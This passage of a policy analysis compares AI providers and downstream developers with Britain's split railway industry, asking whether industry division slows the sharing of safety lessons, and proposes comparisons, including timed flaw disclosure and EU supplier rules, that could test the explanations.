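Partial integration can make developers less willing to report failures. A provider that sells its own customer service agent competes with the developers who build such agents on its model. Those developers may hesitate to tell it in detail how their product failed, since that would also show a competitor how the product works. Railtrack had a similar conflict of interest when it judged its customers' safety cases.

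Changing the structure in either direction is risky. Kemp proposes "safety due diligence" before a major restructuring, to work out who takes over each safety duty and where the new organisation would be vulnerable. He points out that the safety regulator has long published guidance for company directors who restructure a business, but that nothing equivalent seems to apply when a government restructures an industry. An AI firm buying a supplier, or replacing its own testers with a contractor, could do such a review in a few weeks.

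### Tests that would separate the explanations

Three explanations fit most of the cases so far. Splitting an industry may itself stop knowledge from spreading. The problem may instead be a lack of shared institutions, which a divided industry could create without merging. Or companies may be bad at acting on what they know, whoever owns them. The comparisons proposed below would help to tell these explanations apart, but nobody appears to have carried them out.

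| Comparison | Result that would count against division | Result that would point elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Time to correct the same flaw in a provider's own product and in other firms' products built on the same model | Other firms' products stay faulty much longer | Both take equally long, mostly before anyone at the provider understands the report |
| How often a published fault recurs in other firms and in other teams of the same firm | It recurs mainly in other firms | It recurs about as often in the same firm |
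| Products covered by Europe's new supplier duties from December 2027, and those covered from August 2028 | Warnings pass no better in the first group, despite the duties | Warnings pass better in the first group, so rules can make up for division |
| Britain's railway before and after Great British Railways takes over | Repeated incidents at the interfaces it reunites fall faster than other incidents | Both kinds change at the same rate |

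The first comparison is the easiest to make. Computer security researchers already report flaws privately and wait before publishing, so they could report one flaw to a provider and a dozen developers on the same day and record when each product changed. Using one provider's model throughout avoids comparing a rich company with poor ones. The researchers would need to choose a flaw that the developers can fix themselves, because otherwise the provider's central fix would end the experiment for everyone.

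Counting repeats is harder because companies rarely publish faults that stay in-house. It would require knowing when someone first recorded a hazard, when someone understood it, when others heard about it and when they corrected it. Most of those dates are public for the Medicare breach, which is unusual.

The European comparison depends on providers not using the exemption that lets them forbid high-risk uses of their products. Recruitment tools and medical devices also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the law, so researchers would have to compare how each group changed rather than compare the two groups directly.

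The railway comparison is the only one that changes ownership while leaving most of the shared safety bodies in place. Fatal accidents are too rare to use, so it should count more common events, such as trains taking junctions too fast. New signalling will arrive at the same time on some routes, and the reorganisation itself may cause trouble for a few years, so it would help to start collecting the figures now, before the companies merge.
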